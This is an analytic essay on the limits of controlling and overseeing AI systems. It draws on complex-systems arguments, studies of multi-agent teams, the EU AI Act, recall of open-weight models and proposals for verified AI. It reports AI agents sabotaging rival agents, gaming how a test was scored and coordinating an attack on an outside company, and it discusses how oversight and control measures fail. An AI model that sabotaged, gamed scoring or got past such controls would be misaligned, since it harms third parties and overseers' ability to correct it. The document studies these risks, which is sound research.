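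Steinhardt gave two main reasons why such systems are hard to control. One is emergence, meaning that behaviour at one scale doesn't reduce easily to behaviour at a smaller scale, so engineers can't trace a failure to one faulty part. The other is feedback, which can make a system resist a change or overreact to it. Engineers normally rely on dependable parts, modules they can test separately, and backups. But the parts of a neural network interact too much to form clean modules. Several parts may also do the same job, so changing one may have little effect.

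Steinhardt was particularly concerned about emergent goals, which a system pursues although nobody chose them. For example, during the COVID-19 pandemic, people took fewer precautions when cases fell and more when cases rose. As a result, each infected person tended to infect about one other, as if society had been aiming for that number. Steinhardt noted that many kinds of organisation tend to preserve themselves and grow, whatever their official purpose, and thought that AI systems might do the same.

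He drew several safety measures from the comparison:

- Don't let bad behaviour develop in small steps. If the first people to judge a model's answers make many mistakes, it may learn to fool them and then get better at this as the judges improve. It is safer to start with good judges.
- Consider not building some systems, especially those that copy themselves or evolve quickly.
- Use a variety of models, so that one can act as a check on another.
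- Avoid loops that reinforce themselves, such as an AI that rapidly improves its own abilities.
- Start with a small system that is safe and keep it safe as it grows, instead of trying to correct a large one at the end.
- Train models to have limited aims and to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point.

The first of these fits the giant-plate experiment, in which bacteria reached the highest dose in steps but never in one jump. AI Safety Book's *Complex Systems for AI Safety* agrees with the fifth, that enlarging a safe system is more likely to work than building a large one from scratch, but warns that new behaviour can appear as a system grows, so the safety of the small version does not guarantee that the large one will be safe.

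### Objections to the comparison

Bacteria, drivers and traders benefit from getting around a control, but an artificial neuron has nothing to gain. Steinhardt anticipated this objection and replied that groups of neurons might come to act like agents, much as a compulsion in a human brain can resist treatment. He added that networks interact with users and firms, which are agents. The first reply is speculative, and the second concerns the population of networks, users and firms rather than the network itself.

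A system can be adaptive in the strict sense without being made of agents. A neural network in training is one example. *Complex systems research as a field and its relevance to AI* quotes David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, who reserves the term "complex system" for systems that encode the world they live in. This definition excludes a hurricane but includes a brain and a microbe's genome, neither of which is made of agents in the sense that a market is. It also includes a trained network, because its weights store a great deal about the world.

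Critics also objected that most of Steinhardt's examples describe only a single attempt at control. In one, a city builds a highway and the traffic returns. Real controllers can see what went wrong and try something else, such as a congestion charge. The objection is fair as long as people can detect their mistakes and survive them. AI Safety Book also predicts that making AI safe will take trial and error, which works poorly when people can't reverse a failure.

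The most serious objection to comparing AI systems with other complex adaptive systems is that the label fits both sheepdogs and stock markets, so it can't by itself show how hard a neural network is to control. Steinhardt's list of complex adaptive systems includes firms and human brains, yet owners manage firms and parents bring up children. A sheepdog's brain has a vast number of neurons that adapt to experience, and a shepherd can direct the dog with a whistle. One participant in *Complex systems research as a field and its relevance to AI* complains of never having found an explanation of the field that specified what wasn't a complex system.

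Developers can also control a model in ways that nobody can control a market or a forest. They choose its training data, can test it in millions of situations, and can restore an exact copy after every experiment. These advantages are large in a laboratory, but they shrink once the model becomes an agent with a memory and acts in an economy, which nobody can restore to an earlier state.

### What groups of agents have done since

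When Steinhardt wrote his essay, chatbots were new and few people used AI agents for serious work. He conceded that resistance to change and emergent goals weren't yet common in neural networks. By 2026, researchers could look for these problems in teams of agents.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of AI agents were better than single agents at meeting business goals but worse at following ethical rules. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. In one of its tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than \$1,000 per patient on average, which was impossible. Treatment cost \$4,000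 and sending a patient home cost \$500, so catching the required 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least \$1,445 per patient.

A single agent working on this task usually gave more weight to catching cases than a team did. Each team had eight programmers and a manager, which divided up the work. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, teams missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 cases than single agents did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. A small gap on one task is weak evidence of a small gap on another, because in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

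Much of the sepsis gap seems to have come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it, especially if the fault lay outside their own part. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these differences, the gap shrank by 84 per cent. But in the news task, the same explanation consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

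Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat didn't reliably help either. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent, except that one model still fell 8 points short on the news task.

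These results don't show how common such gaps are, because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models and chose tasks on which earlier work had already found a gap. They also treated the single agent's choice as the standard, although the teams' programs, which missed more cases, cost less to run.

Agents that work for different people have even more trouble. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single coordinator that served everyone, across 77 scenarios in which the users shared a scarce resource. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, with teams whose agents could message one another. Figures for the first two settings are percentages of the best possible result, and those for the clinic are the percentage of urgent patients booked in time without another patient losing out.

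| What the users shared | Team | Coordinator | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30% | 64% | A lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for software changes | 81% | 92% | Knowing the priority order, and dropping the last change |
| A clinic's calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | Stricter instructions on booking urgent patients |
| A group order or booking | About half the coordinator's success rate | | Making agents read their messages before they commit |

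With these remedies, teams did better than the coordinator in the queue and the clinic, and in all but the largest groups sharing a budget. But each remedy suited its own setting. For group orders, letting only a lead agent check out did no better than running the failed cases again. And in the clinic, where agents could already see shared notes about patients, Opus 5 teams did better without messages, at 81 per cent against 69.5 per cent with them, in the cases where both versions ran.

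Identical agents also tend to make identical mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 copies of a model started on the same project at once, 18 independently gave their work the same name. That was harmless, but similar behaviour did cause harm in a run where agents competing for a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.

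Suppose a bank uses 100 agents, each of which makes a certain mistake on one day in 100. If the mistakes are independent, about one agent makes it on a typical day, and the chance that ten or more do so on the same day is less than one in ten million. If the agents are identical and face the same situation, all 100 make it together on one day in 100. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but identical agents make far more of them on the worst day. This supports Steinhardt's advice to use a variety of models.

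More capable models don't always behave worse in groups. Anthropic gave three agents contradictory instructions about the same software without telling them about one another. Every model tested began sabotaging its rivals' work. With the two oldest models, most conflicts ended by force or not at all, but with the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce.

The most serious case so far occurred in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test began to coordinate. About 700 of them took part in an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

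The testers had set up many separate systems but got something closer to one large system. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson rightly concludes that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily safe, but also notes that the agents that joined in may already have been looking for ways to cheat. The incident is therefore evidence that agents can do more harm as a group than they could alone. It is weaker evidence that a group corrupts agents that would otherwise behave well.

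### How far the argument applies

For a trained model with fixed weights, the general argument is weak. Premise 3 doesn't apply, and premise 2 applies only to the input. That leaves premise 1, which limits prediction but not necessarily control. A clinic that lets a model choose among three approved letters to patients can't always predict the choice, but it knows the worst letter the model can send. The argument gets stronger as the range of possible outputs widens, because it becomes harder to say in advance which are acceptable.

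With an agent, much depends on decisions its owner makes. Memory makes the agent adaptive and tools make it open, so an owner who clears the memory after each task and allows only a few tools has removed most of what premises 2 and 3 rely on. An agent that runs for months, rewrites its own instructions and has access to the whole internet fits the argument much better. (The selection argument in the section on adaptation concerns a more extreme case, in which AI no longer has an owner who could restrict it.)

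A population of agents, users and firms is complex, adaptive and open, so nobody can expect absolute control over it, any more than over an economy. How much people can achieve with partial influence depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can appoint a safety lead, change their instructions, switch them off or use the remedies that worked for Srinivasan and colleagues. If several organisations share a platform, each controls only its own agents and has to rely on common rules for the others. The open internet has no central authority, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody can count on a lead agent in systems that arise without a designer. An organisation there can still limit what its own agents do, but it can only influence how other agents respond.

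## What AI oversight can and cannot guarantee

An organisation can prevent its own AI agents from doing something, or it can find out what they did and respond. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call the first control and the second oversight. Control means preventing failures through measures taken before or while a system runs. Oversight means detecting failures, repairing the damage, and giving people reasons to avoid future ones. Oversight prevents a failure only when it is combined with control. For example, a fault that testers find before release can still cause a failure until somebody fixes it or restricts the system.

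Whether something counts as oversight or control can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. An inspector who rejects bad products at the end of an automated production line oversees the machinery, but is also part of the factory's control over what it ships.

### What control and oversight each need

According to Manheim and Homewood, control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge each case in real time. Engineers can define the limits for a car's fuel injection because they know the system and the conditions it will meet. Manheim and Homewood say that designing such limits becomes impossible if the context changes or nobody has restricted what the system may do. The claim about context is too strong, because a spending limit holds even in situations that nobody listed.

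Judging an AI agent's actions in real time requires attention, understanding and enough time. If the agent takes one action a second and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, reviewing everything takes 30 people. A single reviewer would have to leave 29 of every 30 actions unchecked or approve them without looking. Manheim and Homewood warn that some systems include a person only as a formality, which makes a largely automatic process appear to involve human judgement.

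Oversight depends above all on noticing failures, which can be difficult when a system affects the evidence used to judge it. If a program forecasts more crime in one district and sends more police there, they record more crime, which makes the forecast look right. Oversight depends next on whether people can undo the harm, as a bank often can with a fraudulent payment but nobody can with a leaked secret.

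Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure of how well this works:

$$\text{coverage} \times \text{detection} \times \text{remediation}$$

If overseers examine 90 per cent of a system's decisions, notice 80 per cent of the harmful errors among them, and correct 75 per cent of those they notice, they correct 54 per cent of all harmful errors. To correct 95 per cent, they would need a rate of about 98 per cent at each of the three steps.

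### The European requirement

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These are mainly systems used for certain listed purposes, such as hiring and education, or as safety components in regulated products. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override its decisions, and stop it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

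When a system identifies someone at a distance, such as by their face, the law requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, though it allows exceptions for policing and border control. The second check adds little if the same thing misleads both people, for example if they both trust the system too much or the two faces look alike.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

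| Date | What the oversight requirement covers from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | New systems for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities |

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

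Other older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company that puts a hiring program on the market in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without meeting the requirement, as long as it avoids a major redesign. This gives companies a reason to launch early and leave old designs unchanged, which is the kind of adaptation that premise 3 predicts.

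The requirement also fits AI agents poorly. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, so the oversight rule may not cover an agent for general office work. They add that close oversight is expensive and removes much of the benefit of an agent that can work alone.

A system that fully meets the requirement can still produce a bad result. The Act obliges companies to make intervention possible, but overseers may notice a problem too late or choose badly.

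### What each measure can achieve

The measures available to developers, companies and governments differ in what they aim for, and each depends on assumptions that can fail:

| Measure | Aim | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to behave well | Influence | Real tasks resemble those in training and testing, and nobody retrains the model |
| Fines, liability and accident reports | Influence | Somebody detects the harm and can trace it, and the penalty outweighs the gain |
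| Limits on permissions, money and computing power | Bounding | The limits cover every route to the harm, and the system can't change them |
| Human approval of irreversible actions | Bounding | People can recognise these actions, understand them and refuse in time |
| Shutdown | Removal from one place | Somebody notices the problem in time, and stopping does no harm |
| Withdrawal of a model | Removal from everywhere | The developer holds every copy |

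Manheim and Homewood count training as control because it happens before a failure. But it should count as influence based on its effect, because it makes bad behaviour rarer without blocking it. Suppose training reduces harmful errors from one task in 1,000 to one in 100,000. That is a large improvement, but a model that performs a million tasks a day will still make about ten harmful errors in that time.

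An improvement in one setting may also disappear in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. The system did much better there with newer models, better tools and a second AI agent as "chief executive". But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, the same system lost over \$1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

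A spending limit works differently. If the agent can pay only with a card that the bank caps at \$500 in total, it can't spend more than that, however badly it reasons or however cleverly customers manipulate it. But the limit covers only spending on that card. It wouldn't have prevented the loss of the PlayStation if that was already in stock, and a hundred agents with a card each could spend \$50,000 between them.

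Shutting a system down is harder than it looks. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an emergency switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody has specified those events beforehand, and an agent in a new situation may cause trouble that nobody listed. A person with a stop button doesn't need a list, but does have to notice the trouble. Stopping can also cause harm. For example, an agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave some of them in neither the old system nor the new one. Restoring the system to an earlier state helps only if a safe earlier state exists, and it can't reverse outside effects such as emails the agent has already sent.

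### Taking a model back

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can switch it off, and customers lose access at once. This makes the model easier to eliminate than smallpox or screwworms, provided nobody has stolen a copy. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, and once people have done so, the developer can't recall those copies.

Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model, and a government persuades them to delete it, with each person 99.9 per cent likely to do so. On average ten copies survive, and the chance that none does is about one in 22,000. Any surviving copy can be duplicated to supply everyone else again, whereas a surviving rat needs food and a mate to reproduce. On the Dahlem scale, organisations can eliminate a downloaded model from their own computers, but nobody can count on eradicating it everywhere. People may stop using an old model when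 better ones appear, which reduces the harm it does without removing the model itself.

The developer's safeguards may not stay with the copies either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, says users can remove the safeguards from one recent Chinese open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

That report, published in November, also bears on how long elimination takes. The committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, adaptable and good. Their chairmen write that replacing such models "can take months of work" and that tracing models that others have adapted and renamed is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. For example, Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According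 to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and expected to need six months to replace one that it had built into a larger system. It could switch away from most of the others almost immediately, IANS reports. Replacement time therefore seems to depend less on the model than on how much a company has built around it.

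Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, says the report warns that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. Those figures describe what happened with Chinese network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, for which Congress had to fund a \$5 billion replacement programme. The chairmen fear the same will happen with AI. It could if thousands of organisations each have to find and replace several models, but DoorDash's figures don't show that it will.

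### A theorem about irreversible actions

If people can't recall every model, they may still be able to limit what any model has the authority to do. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, argue that societies stay safe by preventing any single point of failure from causing irreversible harm, rather than by eliminating errors. They offer a theorem to show that this can work without proof that an AI is always right.

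They measure the power of a person, institution or AI by what they call its control mass:

$$C = \lambda \times \iota \times \rho \times \varphi$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of decisions it makes in a given time, $\iota$ is their average impact, $\rho$ is the number of places where each takes effect, and $\varphi$ is the share that it has authority to put into effect without anyone else stepping in to reverse them. The theorem has three conditions:

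- No AI can make an irreversible decision by itself. A decision counts as irreversible if undoing it would be very costly, such as using a weapon or releasing code that spreads by itself.
- No AI directly controls critical resources, which include computing clusters, energy controls, privileged passwords and capital accounts.
- An AI's authority to expand its own abilities and permissions grows no faster than a rate that outsiders have fixed and keep under review.

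If these conditions always hold, Shu and Wei conclude, no AI will ever have a greater control mass than the most powerful human institution.

As stated, the theorem is false. Suppose an AI sets prices for a supermarket chain and makes a million price changes a day, each affecting one shop and having an impact of 1. It has authority to make them without review and nobody steps in to reverse them, so $\varphi$ is 1 and the AI's control mass is 1,000,000. (Reversible changes still count, because the first condition sets $\varphi$ to zero only for irreversible decisions.) The most powerful human institution is the board, which makes ten decisions a day with an impact of 1,000 each, for a control mass of 10,000, a hundredth of the AI's. Yet the AI meets all three conditions, because changing a price back would cost the chain very little, the AI controls no critical resource, and its permissions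 never grow.

The proof avoids such cases by covering only the areas that matter for who is in charge, such as irreversible decisions. The result holds there almost by definition, since an AI with no authority over irreversible decisions has a control mass of zero over them. The supermarket example also suggests that the flaw is in the measure rather than the design. The board can still switch off the pricing program, so most people would say the board remains in charge.

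The conditions are therefore more useful as design rules. Shu and Wei don't claim that the conditions make AI harmless, and whether anyone could follow them in practice depends on several things.

People would have to know which decisions are irreversible. Sending an email is usually harmless, but sending one that contains a secret does permanent damage. A list of forbidden actions will miss some irreversible ones. It is safer to allow only actions that people know they can reverse, just as a gatekeeper can admit only programs of a type known to be harmless, but this rule excludes much of what makes an agent useful.

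Small decisions can also add up. Suppose the rule requires human approval for anything that would cost more than \$10,000 to undo. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions, each costing \$100 to undo, never needs approval, but undoing all of them would cost \$100,000. A limit on the running total would prevent this.

A person also has to make the decisions that the AI isn't allowed to make. If agents propose 1,000 irreversible actions in an eight-hour day, one reviewer has about 29 seconds for each. Shu and Wei warn that a person who merely approves a machine's choices under time pressure isn't really in control, and their theorem doesn't rule this out.

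Some organisations already break the rule about critical resources, for example by giving a trading program direct access to a capital account or a coding agent an administrator's password. To follow the rule, organisations need barriers that agents can't get through. In July 2026, OpenAI's testers meant to keep their agents apart, but the agents coordinated an attack.

The expansion rule limits only how fast an AI can grow. An AI allowed to add 1 per cent of its original capacity every month could have thirteen times that capacity after a century. A cap on total capacity would prevent unlimited growth, as long as nobody kept raising the cap.

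Someone would probably give up the limits on what an AI is allowed to do. Shu and Wei describe how organisations do this in small steps, each of which saves time or money. A company first lets an AI recommend actions, then carry out low-risk ones, then use more tools, then handle exceptions. Meanwhile it cuts the staff who could have done the work, so going back gets more expensive.

An organisation that gives its agents a narrow task could follow all three rules, especially if it limits totals as well as rates. But a society can't rely on everyone following them while anybody can download a capable model and connect it to a bank account.

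### Not building such systems

Because there is no guarantee, Yampolskiy concludes that people shouldn't build superintelligent AIs, and Ellen concludes the same about fully autonomous AIs that no longer need people. Manheim and Homewood cite a 2025 paper in which Mitchell and colleagues also argue that developers should never build fully autonomous AI agents.

The best argument for this position is that people can't learn by trial and error to control a system that could cause an unrecoverable disaster. Keeping a population at zero is also much easier than returning it to zero, which may be impossible once a dangerous model's weights have spread. The case for refraining doesn't require a precise estimate of the risk, only that the possible loss is immense and that nobody can show it to be very unlikely.

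One reply is that a ban is itself an attempt to control a complex, adaptive and open system made up of the companies, governments and researchers who might build AI. Yampolskiy and Ellen's reasoning implies that nobody can guarantee the ban will hold forever. Developers would have reasons to move abroad, work in secret or describe their systems as something the ban doesn't cover. The ban could achieve at most elimination on the Dahlem scale, because people would still know how to build such systems and enforcement could never stop.

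A ban on dangerous AI systems can't be perfect, but it can still be worth supporting as a way to influence AI development without fully controlling it, much as doctors influence the body. A ban that delays a dangerous system by twenty years gives people that long to study the problem. It is easier to enforce if building the system takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and harder if better methods reduce the computing power required. An imperfect ban also carries a risk that an imperfect drug trial doesn't, because the developers who ignore it may be the least careful.

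Another reply is that the argument covers fewer systems than the slogan suggests. It doesn't apply to a model that chooses among three approved letters, and it applies only weakly to an agent whose owner can clear its memory and restrict its tools. Supporters of a ban have to define which systems it covers in a way that inspectors can check. "Superintelligent" is a poor criterion, because people might discover that a system is superintelligent only after building it.

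### Accepting a stated risk

Aviation regulators accept a small risk of disaster, set a limit on it, and require backups. Kolt and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, though with less confidence in the numbers. They draw on public health and climate policy, where governments also have to act under deep uncertainty. They propose risk thresholds at which regulators would intervene, and institutions that can adapt as AI changes.

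The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving societies time to adjust. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because those organisations would become single points of failure.

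Resilience helps even when nobody has foreseen the cause of a failure. Suppose a cyberattack disables a hospital's computers once every ten years and recovery takes 30 days, an average loss of three days a year. Better security that halves the number of attacks would reduce the loss to a day and a half. Backups and practised paper procedures that shorten recovery to three days would reduce it to about a third of a day, and they would help just as much after a flood.

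Chin and colleagues add that people can keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, without directly controlling AI. AI could also disrupt the food supply without taking control of anything. On this view, a government should worry less about predicting every AI system and more about keeping food in shops if several systems fail.

Resilience cannot help after a disaster with no survivors, which is the case that concerns Yampolskiy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios assume an AI will already have a great deal of power, and that people can avoid giving it that power. It is reasonable to hope that cautious organisations will do so, but as Shu and Wei point out, the pursuit of efficiency pushes companies to give AI more power.

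The approach also requires people to adapt at least as fast as the threats do. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the tool they used ran on a Chinese open-weight model. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its rules for high-risk systems will not fully apply until August 2028. Legislators changed the Act in 2026, but mostly by postponing and simplifying it. With delays this long, regulators are like Meadows's colleague across campus, adjusting the thermostat hours after somebody complained of the cold.

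Any statement of residual risk also needs evidence. Manheim and Homewood want developers to set out, for each risk, which measure addresses it, what the measure assumes, how it could fail and when somebody will review it. They regard a bare claim of "a human in the loop" as worthless. Publishing this account would let outsiders check it and would reveal risks that no measure addresses. But they concede that the most advanced AI may pose "unknown unknown" risks, which no such account can include. They are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems, but advise against relying on oversight or control to make many proposed autonomous systems safe.

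### Building only what people can verify

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other computer scientists, proposes a more ambitious approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may guarantee only a limit on the probability of harm.

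The approach doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI thinks. Manheim and Homewood argue that people can't usefully oversee code while an AI writes it, for example, because even the developers often don't know what a change will do. People can still check the finished code with tests or proofs. General undecidability theorems don't rule out the approach either, because the developer can reject any system that comes without a proof.

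The trouble is that the proof is about the model and not the world. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a billion, provided the world model is correct, and there is one chance in 1,000 that the model leaves out something important. Then

$$P(\text{disaster}) \le \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} + \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

which is hardly better than one in 1,000. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would change almost nothing. Only a better world model would help, and the more open the system is, the harder it is to know what the model has left out.

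Progress on the three parts has been uneven. AI has made proofs much faster to produce, as the team that verified the xv6 kernel in 102 days showed. But an operating system has an exact specification and runs on a machine that engineers designed. Nobody has a comparable specification for "do no harm" or a comparable model of a city. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the approach, and in November 2025 Manheim and Homewood still described reliable world models as something researchers were working towards.

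Developers can guarantee some limits on what an AI does by choosing tasks for which a simple model is enough. An AI can use any method to adjust an infusion pump if a small, verified program refuses every dose outside the range a doctor has set. As long as the pump and its sensors work, the proof rules out an overdose beyond that range, but it doesn't show that the dose is the best one or that the doctor chose the right range. No similar program could check everything a general assistant might do for a company, so a rule to build only what people can verify would, for now, prohibit most of the agents that companies already use.
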